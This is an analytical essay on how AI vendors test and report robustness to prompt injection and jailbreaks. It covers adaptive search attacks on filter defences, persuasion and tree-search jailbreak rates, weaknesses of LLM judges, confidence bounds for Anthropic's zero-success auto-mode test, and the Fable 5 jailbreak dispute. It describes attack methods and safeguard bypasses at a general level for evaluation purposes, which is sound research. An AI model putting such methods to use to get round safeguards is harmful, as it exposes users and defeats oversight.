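| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
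| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack without any defence, so anyone who added one could have reported a 0% attack success rate and credited the defence. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, but Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They expect that a bigger budget would close the gap, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

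In each of the 29 scenarios that both human participants and the search attack faced, at least one participant succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, even though it could see how confident each filter was that a text was malicious, which a real attacker may not be able to see. The participants did not know which defences they faced, or whether they faced any.

The paper does not show that every defence fails. The researchers left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injections in most of their scenarios could not change a plan already made. Such designs suit only some tasks. Filters can also make an agent less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks on its own and 39% with PIGuard. An agent that does nothing would have an ASR of zero, so a robustness claim should also include a measure of usefulness.

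### Why a near-zero score can mislead

Developers usually know the standard attacks when they build a defence. They may train on these attacks, tune wording against them, or drop designs that do badly on them. A low attack success rate on the same attacks then mainly shows that the tuning worked. Nasr and colleagues add that public attack sets are small, which makes overfitting easy.

A bigger test set does not help if all its attacks are alike. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured Spotlighting on 1,000 generated documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack. A defence that stopped all 1,000 would probably have a true failure rate below 0.3% on attacks of that type, but the result would be almost no evidence of how it handles other types.

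The reason a defence works also matters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a version of Spotlighting worked mainly by disrupting how the model splits an attacker's words into tokens, the units it reads. The model had not learned to distrust the text in general. The paper predicts that the protection will be weak in some languages, so testing only in English would miss this weakness.

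Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call MELON a "provable defense" in their paper's subtitle. They tested it on AgentDojo and left out some attacks on web agents because those attacks had low success rates or unrealistic assumptions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. MELON therefore relied partly on secrecy, but security engineers normally assume that attackers will learn a system's design, and anyone can read the MELON paper.

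### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and a point release

Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study used 7,826 harmful intents (requests that a model should refuse) in ten categories, from privacy to child safety. Franco used four techniques. Tree search and iterative refinement rewrite the prompt in response to the model's answers, persuasion reframes it once without feedback, and static obfuscation disguises it with fixed templates.

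An automatic scorer flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from five vendors then reviewed them. A success counted only if at least four judges confirmed it. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which confirmed at least 99% of the apparent successes it reviewed, so its vote carried almost no information.

Static obfuscation, which uses fixed templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Tree search succeeded in 8.52% and 5.02% of attempts, respectively. A vendor that tested Opus 4.8 only with static obfuscation could truthfully publish an attack success rate about one-fiftieth of the rate for tree search.

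Franco later added Fable 5.1, a minor update. Only tree search and persuasion ran in full against all three models, so the overall rates below combine those two techniques, with 15,652 attempts per model.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both techniques | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
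| Tree search, responses only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, responses only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The overall attack success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1. Persuasion attacks account for most of the increase, with confirmed successes rising from 33 against Fable 5 to 597 against Fable 5.1. But tree search on child-safety requests succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (5.49%) than against Fable 5 (10.17%).

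### Refusing more often and being harder to break

Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the attempts, and an empty response cannot count as harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only attempts that drew a response. For tree search, Fable 5's advantage nearly disappeared, with a rate of 9.74% compared with 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better under tree search mostly because it declined to engage, not because it was harder to break when it did engage. For persuasion, the gap remained, so Fable 5 does seem to be more robust there.

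This distinction is useful, but the recalculation has two problems. It counts a written refusal as a response, so it shows whether a model produced text, not whether it complied. It also covers different requests for each model. Depending on which requests Fable 5 didn't respond to, the remaining ones could be harder or easier to exploit than those Opus 4.8 responded to. It would be fairer to compare the models only on requests that all three responded to.

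Which rate matters depends on the buyer. A bank that mainly wants to avoid harmful output can use the ordinary rate, because silence protects it as well as a good refusal does. A buyer whose staff ask legitimate questions about fraud or malware also needs to know how often the model stays silent in response to those questions. If the vendor later makes the model less evasive, some of the protection from silence will be lost, which may be part of what happened in Fable 5.1.

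### How often a claim needs retesting

The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 suggests that vendors should retest at every release, including point releases, and report the results by category. A buyer who relied on Fable 5's 0.42% for persuasion would have badly misjudged Fable 5.1. OpenAI's connector scores also got worse from one model to the next, which is another reason to retest each release.

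The size of the change is less certain, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both techniques, whereas the increase was concentrated in persuasion. But persuasion gets only one try, so it may depend more on the attacker's skill than tree search does, which can recover from a poor start. Franco has not retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the question. A vendor that upgrades its attacker should run it against both the old and new models.

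Claims can also go out of date when the model stays the same, because attacks get better, as they did before Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve defences. A vendor therefore also needs to retest each version at fixed intervals for as long as it sells that version. Gray Swan hopes to update its injection benchmark every quarter through new competitions.

### The Gray Swan competition

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe one of these competitions. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for a $40,000 prize pool. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each model.

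Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. Attackers still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Anthropic, whose model came first, had proposed the competition, but participants saw only random pseudonyms for the models.

Anyone could enter this competition, and participants chose which models and scenarios to attack and when to give up, so the models did not face the same attackers or the same number of attempts, as they can in a laboratory test. A few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successful attacks. However, most models drew 130 to 160 attackers each, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The ranking is therefore probably sound, though the exact success rates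 would change with different participants.

The submission process also affected the percentages. Participants could try an attack, watch the agent's response, and submit the attack for a verdict only if the response looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and the overall success rate was 12.8% of submissions or 3.2% of all attempts. The published rates use attempts, so a successful attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

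In other ways the competition was easier for attackers than real life. They could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger, and Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off any filters. The results therefore describe models without the safeguards that a buyer may get. The reported rates average over beginners as well as experts, and a team of experts with the same information might do much better. Dziemian and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

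The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore get an excellent score almost automatically.

Successful attacks didn't always work a second time, even on the model they had originally broken. A vendor that fails to reproduce a reported break in one try therefore hasn't shown that the report was wrong. If an attack works half the time, a single rerun has a 50% chance of failing, but five reruns have only about a 3% chance of all failing.

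### When the judge is wrong

Testers usually rely on a language model to judge whether a chat answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four such judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges averaged only slightly better than chance. One widely used judge was right 45% of the time on one group of answers and 58% on another.

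These figures apply to hard cases, because the people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But an ASR is a count of flagged answers, so the hard cases affect it strongly.

A judge's false positives do more damage when testers sample many answers to each request and count the request as broken if the judge flags any of them. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags a fraction *f* of its answers. If the errors are independent, the reported ASR after *N* answers is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

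| Answers per request | ASR if *f* is 0.1% | ASR if *f* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

If a judge mislabels 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on nearly two-thirds of requests after 100 answers each. Real errors cluster on particular requests, so the apparent failure rate rises more slowly as answers are added. Still, one attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* samples up to 10,000 answers per request. On one model, it had the highest reported attack success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

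In Franco's results, an automatic scorer greatly overstated the success of attacks on Opus 4.8. Iterative refinement could make up to 96 tries at each request (12 rounds in eight parallel streams) and stopped when the scorer flagged a success. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged successes. The 333 confirmed cases imply about 2,150 flagged ones out of 4,346 requests, so the scorer alone would have given an attack success rate of about 49%, compared with the panel's 7.66%. The panel's figure may also be too low, because a false alarm ended the attack early, when further tries might have succeeded.

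*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the reported attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. An attack with a reported ASR of 90% has a corrected ASR of 18% if the judge's precision is 20%. An attack with a reported ASR of 50% has a corrected ASR of 35% if the precision is 70%, so it is more effective despite its lower reported ASR. Testers can also keep going after the first flagged answer. At 20% precision, collecting ten flagged answers instead of one raises the chance of at least one real break from 20% to 89%, if the judge's errors are independent.

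Adding more judges has limited benefit. The same paper found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Franco's panel has had no large human audit, and its results depend heavily on how many votes are required. Fable 5's rate is 4.45% if one judge's vote is enough and 0.82% if all five must agree. The order of the models can also change. Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough and better when three or more are required. A vendor could choose the rule after seeing the results, so it should state the rule beforehand.

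### Cost, skill and the stated budget

Vendors have reasonable objections to making adaptive tests the standard. The tests are expensive, and Franco abandoned iterative refinement against Fable 5.1 after running out of credit. They are also hard to standardise. Nasr and colleagues had to use different attacks and benchmarks for different defences, and warn that their figures may not be comparable between them.

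Results also depend on who does the testing. Nasr and colleagues compared humans with the search attack on 29 scenarios, but only three people attempted all of them. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack's 69%. In the same competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The rate was probably higher with the filter because different people attacked the two setups, or because people who had found one working attack submitted many variations, since the contest rewarded shorter attacks. The filter itself surely did not help the attackers. A vendor could fairly object to a headline that used either number.

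Despite these good reasons not to publish a bare percentage, a vendor can still say what it did. For example, it could claim that a named search attack, with a named attacking model and 800 queries per scenario, succeeds in fewer than half of 80 listed scenarios. That claim would have been true of GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, where the attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios. Someone who repeated the test several times and kept getting 60% would have refuted it.

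An attacker's skill is harder to state than a number of queries, but testers can measure it indirectly by also attacking an undefended system. Nasr and colleagues did this in their competition and with the search attack, which broke undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, typically within 13 queries. An attack's failure against a defended version is some evidence that the defence works if the same attacker broke the undefended one, but it shows little if the attacker failed against both. Common Criteria, an older scheme for certifying security products, goes further and grades the strength of the attacker.

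The prize pools of $20,000 and $40,000 are small sums for a company that trains frontier models, even after adding staff and computing costs. A vendor that can afford only a small test can still publish the result along with the test's budget. It can also report the attack success rate at several points, such as 10, 100 and 800 queries. If the rate is still rising at the last point, buyers will know that an attacker who makes more queries would probably do better.

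## Zero successes in 720 attempts: a test commissioned by Anthropic

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, would soon start in auto mode by default on most plans. In auto mode the agent works without asking the user to approve each step, and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models running in this mode.

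Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs and calls it independent. Trajectory Labs' job advertisement *AI Red Teamer* describes the firm as a startup that works with leading AI companies and red-teams their products. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic, which is a real form of independence, but Anthropic was the client and published the results.

### The test and its results

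Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 indirect prompt-injection scenarios ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test environment, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as a leak of sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing. The agent received tool results as text in some tasks and worked from browser screenshots in others.

The firm also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It ran both products with their automatic reviewer on and again with their checks off. The counts below are Anthropic's published percentages multiplied by 720, the number of attempts per model.

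| Product and setting | Model | Successful attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 each | 0% |
| Claude Code, checks bypassed | Average of latest models | about 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The count in the second row assumes that the average covers the same three Claude models. If so, only about two attacks succeeded without auto mode. If auto mode had done nothing, a new set of 2,160 attempts would still have had about a 13% chance of producing no successes. The test is good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but weak evidence that auto mode adds much protection. Anthropic's browser test for Opus 5 is more informative about auto mode because 3.70% of attempts in that test succeeded without safeguards.

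Anthropic published several caveats. The test used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest versions available to the public on July 17. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could change the results. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at "high". Both agents reached the browser through the same integration, built by Trajectory Labs. This was a fair way to compare them, but it did not test either company's own browser extension or the safeguards in it.

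### How high the true rate could be

As in Anthropic's browser test, a sample with no successes doesn't establish a true rate of zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, gives the usual standard error for a share *s* of *n* independent results as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). When *s* is zero, the standard error is also zero, as if the result were certain.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a run of pure failures became implausible. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

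(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 720, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.42%. If the true rate were any higher, a set of 720 attempts would include at least one success more than 95% of the time.

A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at roughly 3/*n*, because for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 720 attempts, this gives 3/720, or 0.42% again. The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may record no cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and stresses that an unobserved side effect may still exist.

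### Ten runs of one scenario

The figure of 0.42% treats the ten runs of each scenario as ten separate pieces of evidence. They probably aren't. Each run has the same task and the same planted text, and a model that ignores the text once is likely to ignore it again. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario always go the same way. The 720 attempts then contain no more information than 72, and the bound is

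1 − 0.05^(1/72) = 4.1%

If the runs are fully dependent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/72, or 4.2%, which is ten times the bound for independent runs.

Most real tests fall between these extremes. Miller describes standard errors that adjust for related questions as a "sliding scale" between them, and found that on one reading-comprehension test the adjusted error was three times the unadjusted one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the design effect, a measure used by survey statisticians, to AI tests. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation of *ρ* between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1). Dividing the 720 attempts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size.

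| Correlation between runs | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.4 | 157 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate the correlation from 720 failures, but Anthropic's browser test gives some indication. The roughly 48 successes in that test against Opus 5 without safeguards fell in 11 of the 129 environments, whereas independent attempts would have spread them over about 40. That clustering corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4. If attempts within the Trajectory Labs scenarios are similarly correlated, a bound near 2% is more realistic than 0.42%.

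The right bound also depends on which scenarios the claim covers. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of test items from its performance on the wider population of similar items. For these 72 scenarios, 0.42% is a fair bound on the average success rate, even if some scenarios are much harder than others, because runs of the same scenario differ only through randomness in the model and its safeguards. For new scenarios of the same kind, the number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs, since running each of the 72 scenarios 100 times would give 7,200 attempts but test no new situations.

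The 4.1% is also the 95% upper bound on the ASR at 10 for scenarios of this kind, since no attack succeeded in any of the 72 scenarios within ten attempts. That reading doesn't depend on how the runs are related. A buyer worried about a persistent attacker should probably use the 4.1% figure.

Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, and the comparison with Codex also looks less certain when made by scenario. Each scenario ran only ten times, so the 42 successes in Auto-review came from at least five scenarios. If they came from exactly five, the comparison would be five broken scenarios against none, and chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in sixteen. The successes were probably spread across more scenarios, which would make OpenAI's disadvantage clearer. The 137 successes in Full Access came from at least 14 scenarios, too many to attribute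 to chance.

### What the bounds leave out

All of these bounds assume that every success was noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for events when they report none. If the scoring detected only half of the successes, the bound of 0.42% would rise to 0.83%, and the bound of 4.1% to about 8%. It also matters whether the agent ever saw the planted text. For its own browser test, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always sees the attack, but it gives no such assurance for the Trajectory Labs scenarios. The successes against Codex are reassuring because they show that at least some of the attacks reached the agent and that the scoring could detect a success.

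The bounds also assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample from a larger population. No complete list of prompt injections exists to sample from, so that population is at best the scenarios that Trajectory Labs might have written by the same method. Neither the 0.42% bound nor the 4.1% bound applies to attacks unlike those in the sample.

### Held-out and transferred attacks

The scenarios were held out, so Anthropic had no access to them and couldn't tune its models or its classifier to pass. Another test in the same announcement shows why this is useful. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Anthropic could have improved the score on the shared attacks by patching those particular ones. On attacks Anthropic had never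 seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

Over both sets of Apollo's attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's failures. That warning is fair, and it applies equally to Trajectory Labs' result of zero successes, which is just as specific to the attacks used.

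Trajectory Labs optimised its held-out attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the results, and then transferred them to the newer models. Anthropic points out that every model in the comparison therefore faced unseen attacks. This makes the comparison fairer, because no model was tested with attacks built specifically to beat it. But it also makes the attacks weaker than those of an adaptive attacker, and adaptive attacks broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

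Anthropic doesn't report how often the attacks worked on Opus 4.7, the model they were designed to beat. If they succeeded half the time there and never on Opus 5, the newer model is probably much more robust to this style of attack. If they rarely succeeded even on Opus 4.7, the zero is less impressive. The 19.03% against Codex in Full Access shows that they weren't harmless.

### From the test to "every attack"

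The people building Claude Code made much broader claims than the test could support. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* records that Boris Cherny wrote in July that with Opus 5 and layered safeguards, the success rate of prompt injection "drops to ~0". Shortly before the test came out, Cat Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", as quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). Thariq Shihipar commented afterwards that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out.

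Journalists had already drawn a similar conclusion from Anthropic's earlier browser result, as in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Willison was more careful. He asked for more independent confirmation and described a kind of attack that auto mode seemed unlikely to stop.

Within three weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attack outside the test set had succeeded in most of a small number of runs against Opus 5 in auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

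Rehberger's result is consistent with both the literal claim, which covers only the attempts Trajectory Labs had already made, and the statistical bounds, which apply to the average success rate across scenarios. If attacks succeeded 80% of the time in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, the average would be only 0.8%. But an attacker has no reason to choose scenarios at random and will look for the one that works.

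The product had probably changed as well. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, states that starting in auto mode by default requires version 2.1.228 or later. Trajectory Labs recorded its zero successes against version 2.1.205, so nobody who received auto mode by default was running the version it tested. The test can't show whether later versions are safer, though they may well be.

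Rehberger's attack counts most clearly against Wu's statement. A working attack contradicts "every attack", although "pretty much" allows for an unspecified number of exceptions. Cherny's statement is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether the attack was a prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated it as one, but later accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. On that reading, the success rate of prompt injection could still be close to zero, even though a user's agent could be compromised anyway.

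Anthropic's documentation describes a wider purpose for the classifier, which includes blocking anything that "appears driven by hostile content Claude read". By that description, Rehberger's attack looks like a failure of the classifier, whatever the attack should be called. Yet Anthropic told Rehberger, in the researcher's paraphrase, that auto mode was working as designed and was "not a security guarantee".

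This reply is consistent with Anthropic's more cautious writing. Anthropic acknowledged in its August announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and warns in its documentation that it "does not guarantee safety". But the reply is hard to reconcile with the claim to have mitigated nearly every attack. A buyer deciding whether to leave Claude Code running unattended needed a claim stronger than those warnings but weaker than near-total mitigation.

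## The claim of "no universal jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5

Two months before the auto-mode announcement, Anthropic made another claim based on a search that found nothing. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it wrote that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak. The report did not strictly contradict the claim, since even a serious jailbreak need not be universal, but the claim gave officials little help in deciding how worried to be.

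### From the launch to the redeployment

Fable 5 is the general-release version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 adds classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 largely because it felt more confident in these safeguards.

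Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots as proof. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers.

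That reply used a narrower definition than the system card, where Anthropic describes jailbreaks as deliberate attempts to circumvent a system's safeguards. Training a model to refuse is one of those safeguards. By the card's definition, Pliny's result looks like a jailbreak, though perhaps a harmless one.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had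 no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

### The dispute over the Amazon report

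Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

Officials were more concerned with what the underlying model could do. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would not have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

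Anthropic's comparison shows that the vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find. But Amazon's researchers had used code with flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so the comparison can't show what Fable 5 would find with the same technique in code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can spot. Trying the technique on such code would have tested the officials' fear directly, but Anthropic's announcement describes no such test.

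Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that it showed no bypass of the guardrails, only requests that defenders make every day. This seems too generous to Anthropic. Fable 5 had refused a more direct version of the request, so its safeguards were evidently meant to stop something like it, and Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass. Her argument that any fix would make the model less useful for defence has better support, since Anthropic later acknowledged that its new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often.

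Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris says the other signers had not read the Amazon report. The letter is therefore useful evidence about what other models can do, but not about what Amazon found.

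Some criticism concerned the decision process more than the evidence. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner called for clear rules and questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, treats the severity of the jailbreak as unresolved and faults the government for having no standing process to assess it. Treating the severity as unresolved seems the fairest reading of what was public in June, because the government's letter gave no details of its concern and the fullest outside account came from an expert whom Anthropic had approached.

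Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Such a rule would in effect require vendors to show that their models cannot be jailbroken, which testing cannot prove. Anthropic had not claimed that its model met this standard. It suspects that perfect resistance is currently impossible for any vendor, and expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

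The record so far supports Anthropic on this point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's coverage of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The source who spoke to Axios described a more modest expectation, that Anthropic should fix the problem or pause access. A vendor could make this testable by promising, for example, a fix or a pause within 48 hours of confirming a report. In the card, Anthropic says only that it will "move quickly" if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

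### What "universal" covers

In the Fable 5 card, a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, while a task-specific jailbreak unblocks a single task. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic required only that the method unblock "a wide range" of cyber capabilities. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. A technique that unblocked a third of the cyber tasks might fit the June 12 wording but not the card's. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic and other companies are now working on a standard definition as part of a severity scale for jailbreaks.

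The choice of definition affects how to interpret what AISI found before the launch. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps as an agent, but not to complete long tasks reliably.

If the jailbreak worked on most single questions, it would probably count as universal by CNAS's definition. Anthropic avoided this problem at launch by limiting its claim about outside organisations to "long-form agentic tasks", and acknowledged that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Three days later, Anthropic dropped that limit and wrote that no testers had found a universal jailbreak.

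AISI's April test of GPT-5.5 used a clearer criterion. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cyber queries, and AISI found a jailbreak that worked on all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CNAS puts the time needed at six hours. A fixed list avoids arguments about how wide a range of queries a jailbreak must cover. AISI warned against comparing its results to judge whether Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.5, because it had little time with Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

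### Who searched, and on what

The 1,000-hour figure comes from a public bounty in which participants spent most of their time attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic reports a separate private bounty on Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | What the tester achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
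| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some agent steps |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | At least five days | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks |

Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, which works out to 36 seconds each. At that pace, the 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 would take 20 hours, though each may have taken longer. In the card, Anthropic puts the public effort at "on the order of 1,000 hours". In the launch announcement, this became "over 1,000 hours". CyberScoop then reported that Fable 5 itself had undergone 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic considers the two sets of safeguards similar, but part of each is specific to its model.

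The participants also had less access than a real attacker would. They could not rewind a conversation after a block, and they could not fully automate their attacks because they had no access to the API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model. Anthropic lists both limits in the card, but not in the sentence about 1,000 hours that most people read.

Anthropic chose tasks that earlier models could usually complete, so a failure was more likely to reflect the safeguards than a lack of skill. Its automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 57% of the short tasks with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. It completed 5% with Fable 5, which is good evidence of improvement against that attacker.

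When 1,000 hours of searching turn up no universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on how often they could be found. If people like the bounty's participants found them at a steady rate, that rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 1,000 of them each searched for an hour, they would match the public bounty's total hours, and at the highest rate they could expect to find three universal jailbreaks.

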